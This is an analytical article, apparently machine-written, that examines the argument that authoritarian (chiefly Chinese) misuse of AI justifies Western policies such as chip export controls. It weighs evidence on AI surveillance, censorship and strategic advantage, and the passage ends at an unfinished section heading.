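# Authoritarian Misuse of AI as a Justification for Western AI Policy

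## What the argument says and where it came from

The authoritarian-misuse argument is that authoritarian governments pose distinctive dangers with advanced AI, and that Western policy should therefore keep them from leading in it. Politicians, companies and researchers in the United States and allied democracies often make this argument. It is mostly about China, where the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) already runs a high-tech surveillance state and where companies build the closest rivals to the leading American AI models. People have used it to support very different policies, including bans on selling chips to China, fewer rules for AI companies at home and, lately, a plan to slow AI development down.

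In September 2026, people on both sides of a dispute over slowing AI development expressed the same fear. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies slow their progress while preserving the American lead. A day later, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to the same outlet's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). But Bessent left more room for a slowdown than Johnson did, later remarking that the labs could slow down any time they wanted, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If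 AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*.

### Five premises

Proponents seldom set the argument out in steps. Written down, it needs five:

1. AI makes authoritarian rule more repressive and more durable.
2. A lead in AI gives a state power over other states.
3. An authoritarian state could take that lead, and is trying to.
4. Democracies would use the lead acceptably.
5. The proposed policy reduces the danger at a tolerable cost.

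Two of the fullest statements of the argument are Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published in January 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and several measures it recommends would hamper them, so its claims need as much checking as anyone's.

Premise 1 is mainly about manpower. A dictator needs police, soldiers and censors, and there are limits to what they will do. Amodei argues that AI would carry out orders without such limits. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, the region of western China where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. Xinjiang is good evidence that these technologies widen repression, but weaker evidence that they make authoritarian rule more durable, because the CCP had a firm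 hold on the region before any of these systems existed.

The "lead" in premise 2 is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, at the usual pace of progress. Anthropic reasons that a government could deploy a new capability, such as finding flaws in software, within weeks, and that AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. AI models increasingly help to build their own successors, so a lead might widen by itself. In its strongest form, the argument is that a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Amodei's January essay comes close to that claim when it compares a war between a country with powerful AI and countries without it to a war between humans and mice. Anthropic's paper is milder and denies that the competition has a finish line. President Trump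 evidently thinks it has one, since he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" while refusing a slowdown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

Premise 3 makes a claim about ability and a claim about intent. As evidence of ability, Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs near the frontier. For intent, it cites the tens of billions of dollars the Chinese government has put into AI and semiconductors. Spending on that scale is compatible with a drive for world leadership, but also with ordinary industrial policy.

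Proponents say least about premise 4. Anthropic asserts in its paper that elected governments should be responsible for the technology's rules, but says little more about it. Amodei is more worried. In his January essay, he ranks democracies with strong AI industries second among the actors most likely to abuse powerful AI, behind the CCP but ahead of other non-democratic states and AI companies. His reason is again manpower. If a handful of people can operate the tools, a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens. Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule leaves a good deal undecided, as he admits in the case of autonomous weapons.

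Premises 1 and 2 also concern different victims, since the first is about people who live under an authoritarian government and the second is about everyone else. An American lead might protect other countries from Chinese coercion while doing little for people in Xinjiang, because a government with models a year or two old can still watch its own population. Amodei concedes something close to this when he says that even under a balance of power, each bloc could repress its own people. Anthropic answers that a large lead would give the United States bargaining power over the Chinese government and delay its access to the best tools of repression. That may be right, but the case for staying ahead still depends more on premise 2, which is about power between states, than the usual examples of domestic surveillance suggest.

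### Who counts as authoritarian, who counts as Western, and some technical terms

Under an authoritarian government, citizens cannot vote out their rulers in a free election, and no independent court, legislature or press can effectively check those rulers. Anthropic's paper uses the word "authoritarian" without defining it. This hardly matters for China, but it matters more for states between democracy and authoritarianism, including democracies whose safeguards are weakening. Amodei says this weakening has already begun in some democracies.

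"Western" covers the United States and its democratic allies, several of which are in Asia. Anthropic lists Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States as the countries behind the most advanced chips. The allies appear in the argument largely as suppliers and customers. American companies train the leading models and design the leading chips, and the US government writes the most important restrictions on selling them, so the debate is chiefly American. Anthropic hopes for a future in which democracies lead, but all the leading labs in the future it describes are based in the United States. In practice, Premise 4 is therefore about the conduct of the US government and a few companies.

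China features in the argument because Amodei sees it as the country that most combines skill in AI, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. North Korea is more repressive but has almost no AI industry. Some other non-democratic countries host large data centres that could run advanced models but would not enable their governments to develop better ones. Amodei considers these countries less dangerous, though their rulers could in principle seize the data centres.

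A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. One example from spring 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run such models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips. Talent, data and better algorithms also matter, but chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, so a government can restrict them in a way it cannot restrict ideas. It does so through export controls, which are rules that forbid or require a license for the sale of goods, software or technology to foreign buyers.

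The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Users can also remove its safeguards, so Anthropic considers the many Chinese open-weight releases a danger. Bessent, by contrast, told Congress that Chinese companies practise distillation on closed American models, training their own models on the outputs to copy the abilities, and that Americans should push back by developing more open-source AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

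Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. This danger does not depend on who governs the country where the system was built, and it competes with authoritarian misuse for attention. Developing AI faster to stay ahead of China might reduce the risk of authoritarian dominance but raise the risk of losing control. Much of the quarrel in September 2026 was about how to weigh these two risks. In June, Bessent had already ranked China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

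### One threat, several remedies

Most of the policy fights are over premise 5, whether a given measure works without unacceptable downsides. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, calls export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. These positions all appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, and everyone who holds them takes for granted that China must not win.

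The dispute over chips also involves premise 2. As Transformer points out, several Trump officials doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is close. If no sudden breakthrough is coming, there is less reason to deny China chips for a few critical years and more reason to compete for customers. So by "beat China", Anthropic mainly means having the more capable models, while Sacks means a world that runs on American technology.

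Critics dispute the argument's premises as well as its remedy. Transformer disputes the claim in premise 3 that China is trying to take the lead in any race to AGI. It notes that the AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Transformer also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attacks premise 2 and calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the rivalry it describes. Transformer includes damage to cooperation among the harms that premise 5 has to take into account. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant complained that American talk of global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

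Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, objects to the manner of the argument as much as to its content. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, likens the company's policy papers to religious doctrine, citing unquestioned beliefs, appeals to privileged knowledge and a lack of interest in contrary evidence. The charge is partly fair. Anthropic's paper answers some objections, such as the claim that controls will push China to innovate, but it doesn't address whether an American government might misuse the lead, a worry Anthropic's chief executive had raised four months earlier.

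Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see Amodei's proposed slowdown and Johnson's rejection of one as having the same aim, containing China. A state newspaper has its own reasons to publish that view, but Amodei does say openly that his plan would preserve the American lead.

### From 2017 to 2026

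Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Four years later the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was not prepared enough. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

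After ChatGPT came out the following month, a more dramatic version of premise 2 spread among officials. In this version, AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. The best-known statements of this view are two essays from 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China.

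The other essay was Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which set out an "entente" strategy that Amodei credited to a draft from the research institute RAND. In Transformer's summary, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then use their advantage to offer a share of AI's economic benefits to authoritarian countries that turned towards liberal democracy, and to confront those that refused with a superior, AI-enhanced military. The strategy uses premise 2 twice, because the power over other states that makes a Chinese lead frightening is also what the allies are supposed to acquire. Accepting the plan requires a lot of trust in premise 4.

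The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed the policies for winning it. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance, and proposes to win it by removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster and spreading American technology abroad. Anthropic kept pressing for restrictions. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate on the company's behalf that December that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Chhabra, who had worked in the Biden White House, also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

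Anthropic's paper of May 2026 turned this case into two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, the US government has tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted the adoption of American AI. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use that lead to set the rules. In the other, the government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster, in its economy and its military, and wins customers abroad with cheap systems that are good enough. Anthropic judges the contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first and discusses stability only briefly.

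The contrast between the two scenarios is less sharp than it looks. In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the detailed version of the bad scenario American models are still ahead. The paper also puts the American lead in 2026 at "at least several months". The gap in the bad scenario is therefore close to the present one, and the scenario is worse because, two years on, the models on both sides are far more powerful. The two scenarios also leave out some combinations that complicate the argument. China might catch up on home-made chips despite strict controls, which Anthropic considers unlikely, or an American company with a two-year lead might lose control of its own models.

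On the day the paper appeared, American and Chinese delegations were in Beijing discussing guardrails for the most powerful AI models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent said the Chinese government was interested because the United States was ahead. Anthropic also claims that talks go best from a position of strength. In November, before a summit in Shenzhen, Bessent was still saying that the countries would go on competing while a new dialogue on "superintelligence" let them share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

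## Does AI make authoritarian rule harder to escape?

Premise 1, that AI makes authoritarian rule more repressive and more durable, usually contains three claims: AI already helps governments repress people, it will make some regimes permanent, and it does more for autocracies than for democracies. There is good evidence that AI helps governments repress people now, and fair evidence that autocracies put it to more repressive use than democracies do. The claim about permanence is a forecast, and it depends mostly on AI systems far more powerful than any that police in China or elsewhere have used so far.

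### The limit that human enforcers set

A dictator needs police, soldiers and censors, who can refuse an order, do the job badly, warn a neighbour or change sides. If enough of them do so at once, the government falls. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let a huge demonstration pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Rulers who know this have a reason to avoid orders that their men might refuse. If machines do the work, the ruler needs fewer people and can choose them for loyalty, and in the extreme case nobody is left who could refuse.

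This mechanism, which Amodei and Anthropic both rely on, covers surveillance and coercion, and AI has got much further with surveillance. Software is already good at scanning faces, reading posts and sorting reports, but coercion still takes police and soldiers. A government that automates only surveillance needs fewer informers and censors, but it depends on police and soldiers as much as before.

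### Amodei's four tools

Amodei lists four AI tools that could entrench autocracy, one of which is autonomous weapons. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by AI, that could follow every citizen around. Of the four tools, only this one would replace soldiers. Amodei notes that the drones in the war in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but an autonomous swarm that polices a population is still a prediction.

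Surveillance is the clearest example of a tool that already exists. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter's 2025 study of Chinese technology sales, describes what the CCP has built since 1998: population databases linked to internet monitoring, a facial database of every adult citizen, and a surveillance network that already had 176 million cameras in 2017. Amodei predicts that a powerful enough AI could go much further, breaking into most computer systems, reading all electronic communications and listing everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

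His third tool, propaganda, would work through a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. As indirect evidence, he points to people who have already become delusional or infatuated through talking to chatbots. Researchers have so far documented cruder forms of influence. Waight and Yang (2026) and their co-authors showed in Nature that governments can influence AI systems they do not regulate through the text that developers train them on. According to Fortune (2026), several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. Reproducing these phrases is far from brainwashing, and nobody aimed this influence at a particular person.

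The last tool is a strategic adviser, a "virtual Bismarck" that would plan a ruler's diplomacy, economic policy and use of the other three tools. This too is a prediction. It is also the tool most vulnerable to false reports, an old weakness of dictatorships, because even a clever adviser gives bad advice when it is misinformed.

### What police and censors already get from AI

The best measurement of AI's effect on repression comes from purchases by China's local police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition, including 28,023 from public security agencies. They compared prefectures (cities with their surrounding districts) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases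 of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Measuring whether the equipment works is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't control. Some kinds of weather make local protest more likely when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. If facial recognition suppresses protest, such weather should increase unrest less in well-equipped prefectures, and it did. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. The same increase in facial recognition and cameras combined cut it by at least half, whereas cameras alone had no detectable effect. Facial recognition bought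 by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no significant effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-equipped prefectures were richer or better run.

One weakness is that the purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. Another is that in the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter is only just distinguishable from zero. In average weather, prefectures with more cameras and facial recognition had somewhat more unrest, so the equipment may limit surges in unrest without lowering its usual level. Fewer protests also do not necessarily mean a longer-lived regime. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe China's political stability is mainly due to AI, at least not yet.

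The study also gives some support to the enforcer mechanism. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. AI was apparently doing some of the work of patrol officers, but the departments were still hiring and still needed people to make arrests.

Xinjiang is the harshest documented case. Carter and Carter note that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, worked with the facial-recognition company Megvii to improve the CCP's systems there. Anthropic claims that AI has enabled repression in the region on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. This is surely right about monitoring, since no police force could compare millions of faces by hand. But Carter and Carter describe digital surveillance in China as a complement to informants and hired thugs, which suggests that it makes enforcers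 more effective but doesn't replace them. The weather study can't show how much AI adds to repression in Xinjiang, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the region's public security contracts for AI.

Censorship has gone further towards automation. Human reviewers at Chinese companies and government agencies once read and deleted posts, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary on Chinese online speech. By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for that method, and the big platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned to AI. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, a different paper with the same title, analyse an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells commercially. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) cites a count by the advocacy group Freedom House,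 which found that at least 21 countries have laws requiring or encouraging platforms to use machine learning to remove certain political, social and religious content.

Language models should make this even cheaper. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) predicted that a censor could give a model a few examples of dissent and have it find more among millions of messages, a job that once took huge numbers of human analysts. Today's models can easily do this. But the accounts of AI censorship only describe what platforms have adopted. They include no estimate, like the one in the weather study, of how much protest or criticism the censorship prevents.

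### Are the buyers of Chinese systems already repressive?

Government contracts also help the industry grow. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies which won a police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49%. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Anthropic says these exports have entrenched authoritarianism in other countries. Alternatively, governments already intent on repression may seek out the tools.

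*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other high-tech exports. For the United States, the difference was about zero.

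Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but not in the years before. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Governments that bought during unrest also tended to hold less fair elections by the end of the period. The researchers don't claim that the purchases caused this, and think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control. Their data on American exports support this explanation, since elections also got worse, though less clearly, in autocracies and weak democracies that bought from US companies during unrest. The buyer's intentions probably explain much of the decline, because the supplier seems to make little difference.

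Carter and Carter come closer to measuring the equipment's effects after it arrives. They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, comparing each recipient with a combination of countries without such projects, weighted to match the recipient's earlier record. Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, blocked websites and arrests for online content in autocracies. They found none of these effects in democracies, and they attribute the difference to courts, legislatures, independent media and active citizens.

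They also found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei technology. The difference between this and the finding about surveillance AI reflects the products involved. Huawei mostly sells telecommunications networks, which any poor and populous country might want, while governments that buy facial recognition in a year of protests have a narrower purpose. The Huawei finding also strengthens the case that the equipment itself has an effect, because if the buyers were not unusually repressive to begin with, their earlier behavior explains less of what followed.

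So some buyers were already turning to repression, and the technology probably helped them. How much of that help came from AI is uncertain, because Huawei's networks are mainly ordinary digital infrastructure and the data stop in 2017. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, adds that many of the contracts are secret. Researchers have found Huawei devices capable of filtering internet traffic in 72 countries, but evidence that they were used for censorship in only about 18.

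These studies are the main support for the claim that AI aids repression more in autocracies than in democracies. The support is reasonably good, but it concerns averages. Mature democracies import more surveillance AI than other countries, with an average of 18 deals each compared with between 8 and 9. The institutions around the technology protect their citizens, but those institutions can weaken. India, which the Stanford summary counts as a democracy, is a world leader in shutting down the internet. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and lowers their cost wherever they occur, but doesn't create them.

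### The dictator's information problem

The main counter-argument is that repression makes a ruler ignorant. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials who fear for their careers send good news upwards. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI would make this worse. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested that concentrating information in one place, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, would become an advantage with machine learning. They replied that a system trained on falsified reports will repeat the falsehoods, and its decisions will then produce more data with the same slant. Democracies have this problem too, but their critics can point out the mistakes.

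In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to a proper test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in political science. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political-sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the more past censorship and repression there was, the less accurately the AI censored. Citizens who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for a model to learn from. Adding more Weibo data hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it a lot.

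An earlier experiment shows how censored training text can distort AI models. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it, on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, which is censored, linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives than the embeddings trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia did.

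The Twitter result may matter more now than it did in 2023. Developers train today's language models on text from all over the world, so a Chinese censor who starts from such a model probably already has much of the outside data that Yang had to add. This would weaken the censorship part of the argument. Outside data doesn't help a ruler who wants to know what people at home really think, because nobody has written that down. Farrell also points out that the remedy depends on having free societies to learn from, and the global dictatorship that Amodei fears would have none.

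Chinese censors also limit how much information the state loses. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how they concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action and leave many other complaints alone. This lets the central government use the internet to monitor the public while making it hard for people to organise. A regime can also survive a great deal of ignorance. The CCP has ruled since 1949, through disasters that false reports from its own officials made worse. A deluded ruler may govern badly or start a foolish war and still be impossible to remove. The Foreign Affairs essay's subtitle is that AI "Makes Dictators More Dangerous", so it doesn't present the information problem as a reason to relax either.

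### Harder to escape, or impossible?

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would make an autocracy very difficult to overthrow, because the population would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. Today, however, anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, although a government can always afford far more computing power than its opponents.

There is very little direct evidence on how long such regimes last. In their export study, Beraja and colleagues divided autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they had bought during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. With only six transitions, the difference could easily be chance, and the heavier buyers may already have been more determined to stay in power.

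In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction will never give a regime total control. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are a real threat to the regime. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can make the system less sensitive and miss real opponents, or they can investigate everyone it flags, which wastes their time and makes enemies. An equally accurate second check whose errors were unrelated to the first's would reduce the 10,000 to about 100, and AI makes second checks easier to run, so the paper's claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. Some governments are also willing to punish innocent people, so the paper's argument applies better to governments that have to worry about a backlash.

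In 2022, people in China forced a change of policy under the world's most extensive surveillance system, though the CCP's hold on power was never in much doubt. During the pandemic, the government ran a health-code system that gave each person a green, yellow or red status and could confine them to their homes. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their lost savings. Anger at such controls fed the nationwide demonstrations that November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. It then detained some of the demonstrators.

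Iran is a harder case for both sides. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces. This is evidence against the idea that AI surveillance already makes a population docile. But the regime survived by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime's need for human enforcers did not save the protesters, because it found enough people willing to kill, some of them from abroad. Autonomous weapons would matter most in a country where soldiers would otherwise hesitate to fire on protesters.

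Even then, the regime would not necessarily be safe from its own members. Farrell observes that a dictator's most dangerous enemies are often frustrated people within the ruling class. AI could help the dictator spy on them, but it would also give enormous power to whoever ran the system, and that person could turn on the dictator without having to persuade an army. The result might be a new dictator rather than a democracy. Automation might well make authoritarian rule more lasting while making individual rulers less secure.

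Past predictions about technology and dictatorship are a reason for caution. When the internet spread, many scholars and politicians expected it to help citizens organise against repressive governments, and Bill Clinton joked that censoring it would be "like trying to nail Jello to the wall". It did help protest movements in many countries, but Carter and Carter recount that autocracies learned to use the same networks for censorship and surveillance. The claim that AI must make dictatorship permanent is the same kind of forecast in the opposite direction. The precedent isn't reassuring, though, because the optimists were wrong, and the governments that adapted had more money and more control over the infrastructure than their opponents, advantages they would also start with in AI.

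## Would a lead in AI give one state power over others?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Very few advantages are that large. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades and still can't make China, or even North Korea, do what it wants. People disagree about whether a lead of some months in AI could turn into domination, but hardly anyone disputes the modest version of premise 2, that a state with better AI can spy better, fight better and grow richer.

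The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, during which the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, also draws on the nuclear comparison in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute. Wang doubts that AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, but he is not sceptical about AI in general. The comparison has limits. The United States had few bombs at first, and AI, unlike a bomb, can monitor people's communications and already helps to build better AI.

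### How a lead could widen by itself

Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI designs and trains the next, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. In January 2026 he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. Anthropic adds that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The leading country would apply its better models to weapons, hacking and industry, until rivals could no longer match it in any of them.

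Faster AI progress makes a lead more valuable, but not necessarily longer. If two countries are on the same path, eight months apart, and AI capability by some measure doubles every eight months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every two months, the leader's AI is 16 times as capable, but the follower still reaches any given level eight months later. The lead lengthens only if the leader gets more research out of its AI than the follower does and keeps the results to itself.

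American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, so they might well get more research out of their AI. Keeping the results secret is harder, because competitors read published papers, train their own models on the outputs of leading ones (distillation) and hire people who know the methods. Further improvements may also become harder to find. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect the lead to last on its own, since its good scenario for 2028 requires the US government to curb chip smuggling and distillation first.

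There is little sign of a runaway lead so far. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. The two best open-weight models, both Chinese, trailed the closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap narrowed even though AI was by then writing much of the code at Anthropic. But the institute warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

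### Nuclear weapons and other defences

Even a very large lead might not let one nuclear power dominate another, because the weaker side could threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei isn't confident that this deterrent would hold. Powerful AI might be able to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let an aggressor take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear point at which a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so.

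This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that deterrence would fail. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of the other side's weapons at once, without a realistic rehearsal, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Hunting submarines also takes ships and sensors, which a country can't produce as quickly as software. The takeover by propaganda would avoid these problems, but it would require a power of persuasion that no AI has yet shown. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state with a large lead in AI could coerce some of them long before it could coerce a nuclear power, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to take risks for them.

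Amodei also considers the objection that countries will find countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones and better cyber defences. He replies that these will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI, which a runaway advantage could destroy. How close a country's AI must be depends on how easy it is to defend against a given attack. A country eight months behind has AI that would have been the best in the world eight months ago, which may be enough where defending is easier than attacking, but not where it is harder. Amodei is fairly hopeful about cyberattacks, writing elsewhere in the essay that defence could keep up with attack, and ideally outpace it, if people invest in it properly.

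### Ding's objection: electricity took decades

Jeffrey Ding thinks Anthropic badly underestimates how long it takes a state to gain power from an AI capability it already has. In ChinAI, he points out that Anthropic supports its claim about deployment within weeks with a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have overhyped the use of AI in drones, and that armies must solve many problems before they can use AI drones on a large scale.

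Ding's main evidence is historical. In the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are those that almost every industry can use, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. One reason for such delays is that people have to reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

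If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months or even two years matters much less, because the follower will catch up before the leader has reorganised its army and economy. Ding adds that if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the long-term drawbacks of chip controls, such as pushing China to build its own advanced chips, matter more relative to their short-term benefits.

One objection is that AI might do the reorganising itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a self-improving AI system might also work out how to use itself. One reader commented under Ding's newsletter that, apart from one sentence, it dismissed the possibility of self-improving AI. Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies, but he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they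 spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work. They also had to change their jobs from writing software to setting up environments, incentives and feedback loops for AI agents. Ding argues that if three software engineers at an AI company need to make such adjustments, a whole army or economy will need much longer.

The example is weaker than Ding suggests. The Friday clean-ups lasted only for a time, and better models take over work like cleaning up bad code. His general point is stronger, because armies have to buy equipment, train soldiers and persuade commanders to trust a new system, and a better model helps with only some of that. But the delay will vary greatly between uses. A spy agency that wants to break into foreign computers needs a small team of specialists and no new factories, so the history of electricity is weak evidence of how quickly it could use a better hacking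 tool.

Ding also disputes that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, as it does in Anthropic's bad scenario. China has strong cloud-computing companies, including Alibaba Cloud, but Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. Ding thinks the US military probably leads the world in getting private companies to help it adopt cloud computing. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between civilian and military work. Cloud computing is a sensible comparison because most businesses that use AI rent it over the internet, but China has been quick to adopt other technologies, including electric cars and industrial robots. The figures are a good reason to doubt that China would adopt AI faster, though they don't show that it would be slower.

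Finally, Ding argues that Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 present a false choice. He also worries about AI surveillance, but says it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He doubts that the world will divide into an American and a Chinese system, since companies already mix the two. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

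Ding's charge is mostly fair. Anthropic describes its scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, and its paper doesn't rule out a third. But its recommendations are meant to bring about the good scenario, and it doesn't say what the United States should do in a world between the two, where China is a year behind on models, ahead on robots and protected by its own nuclear weapons.

### A lead in what?

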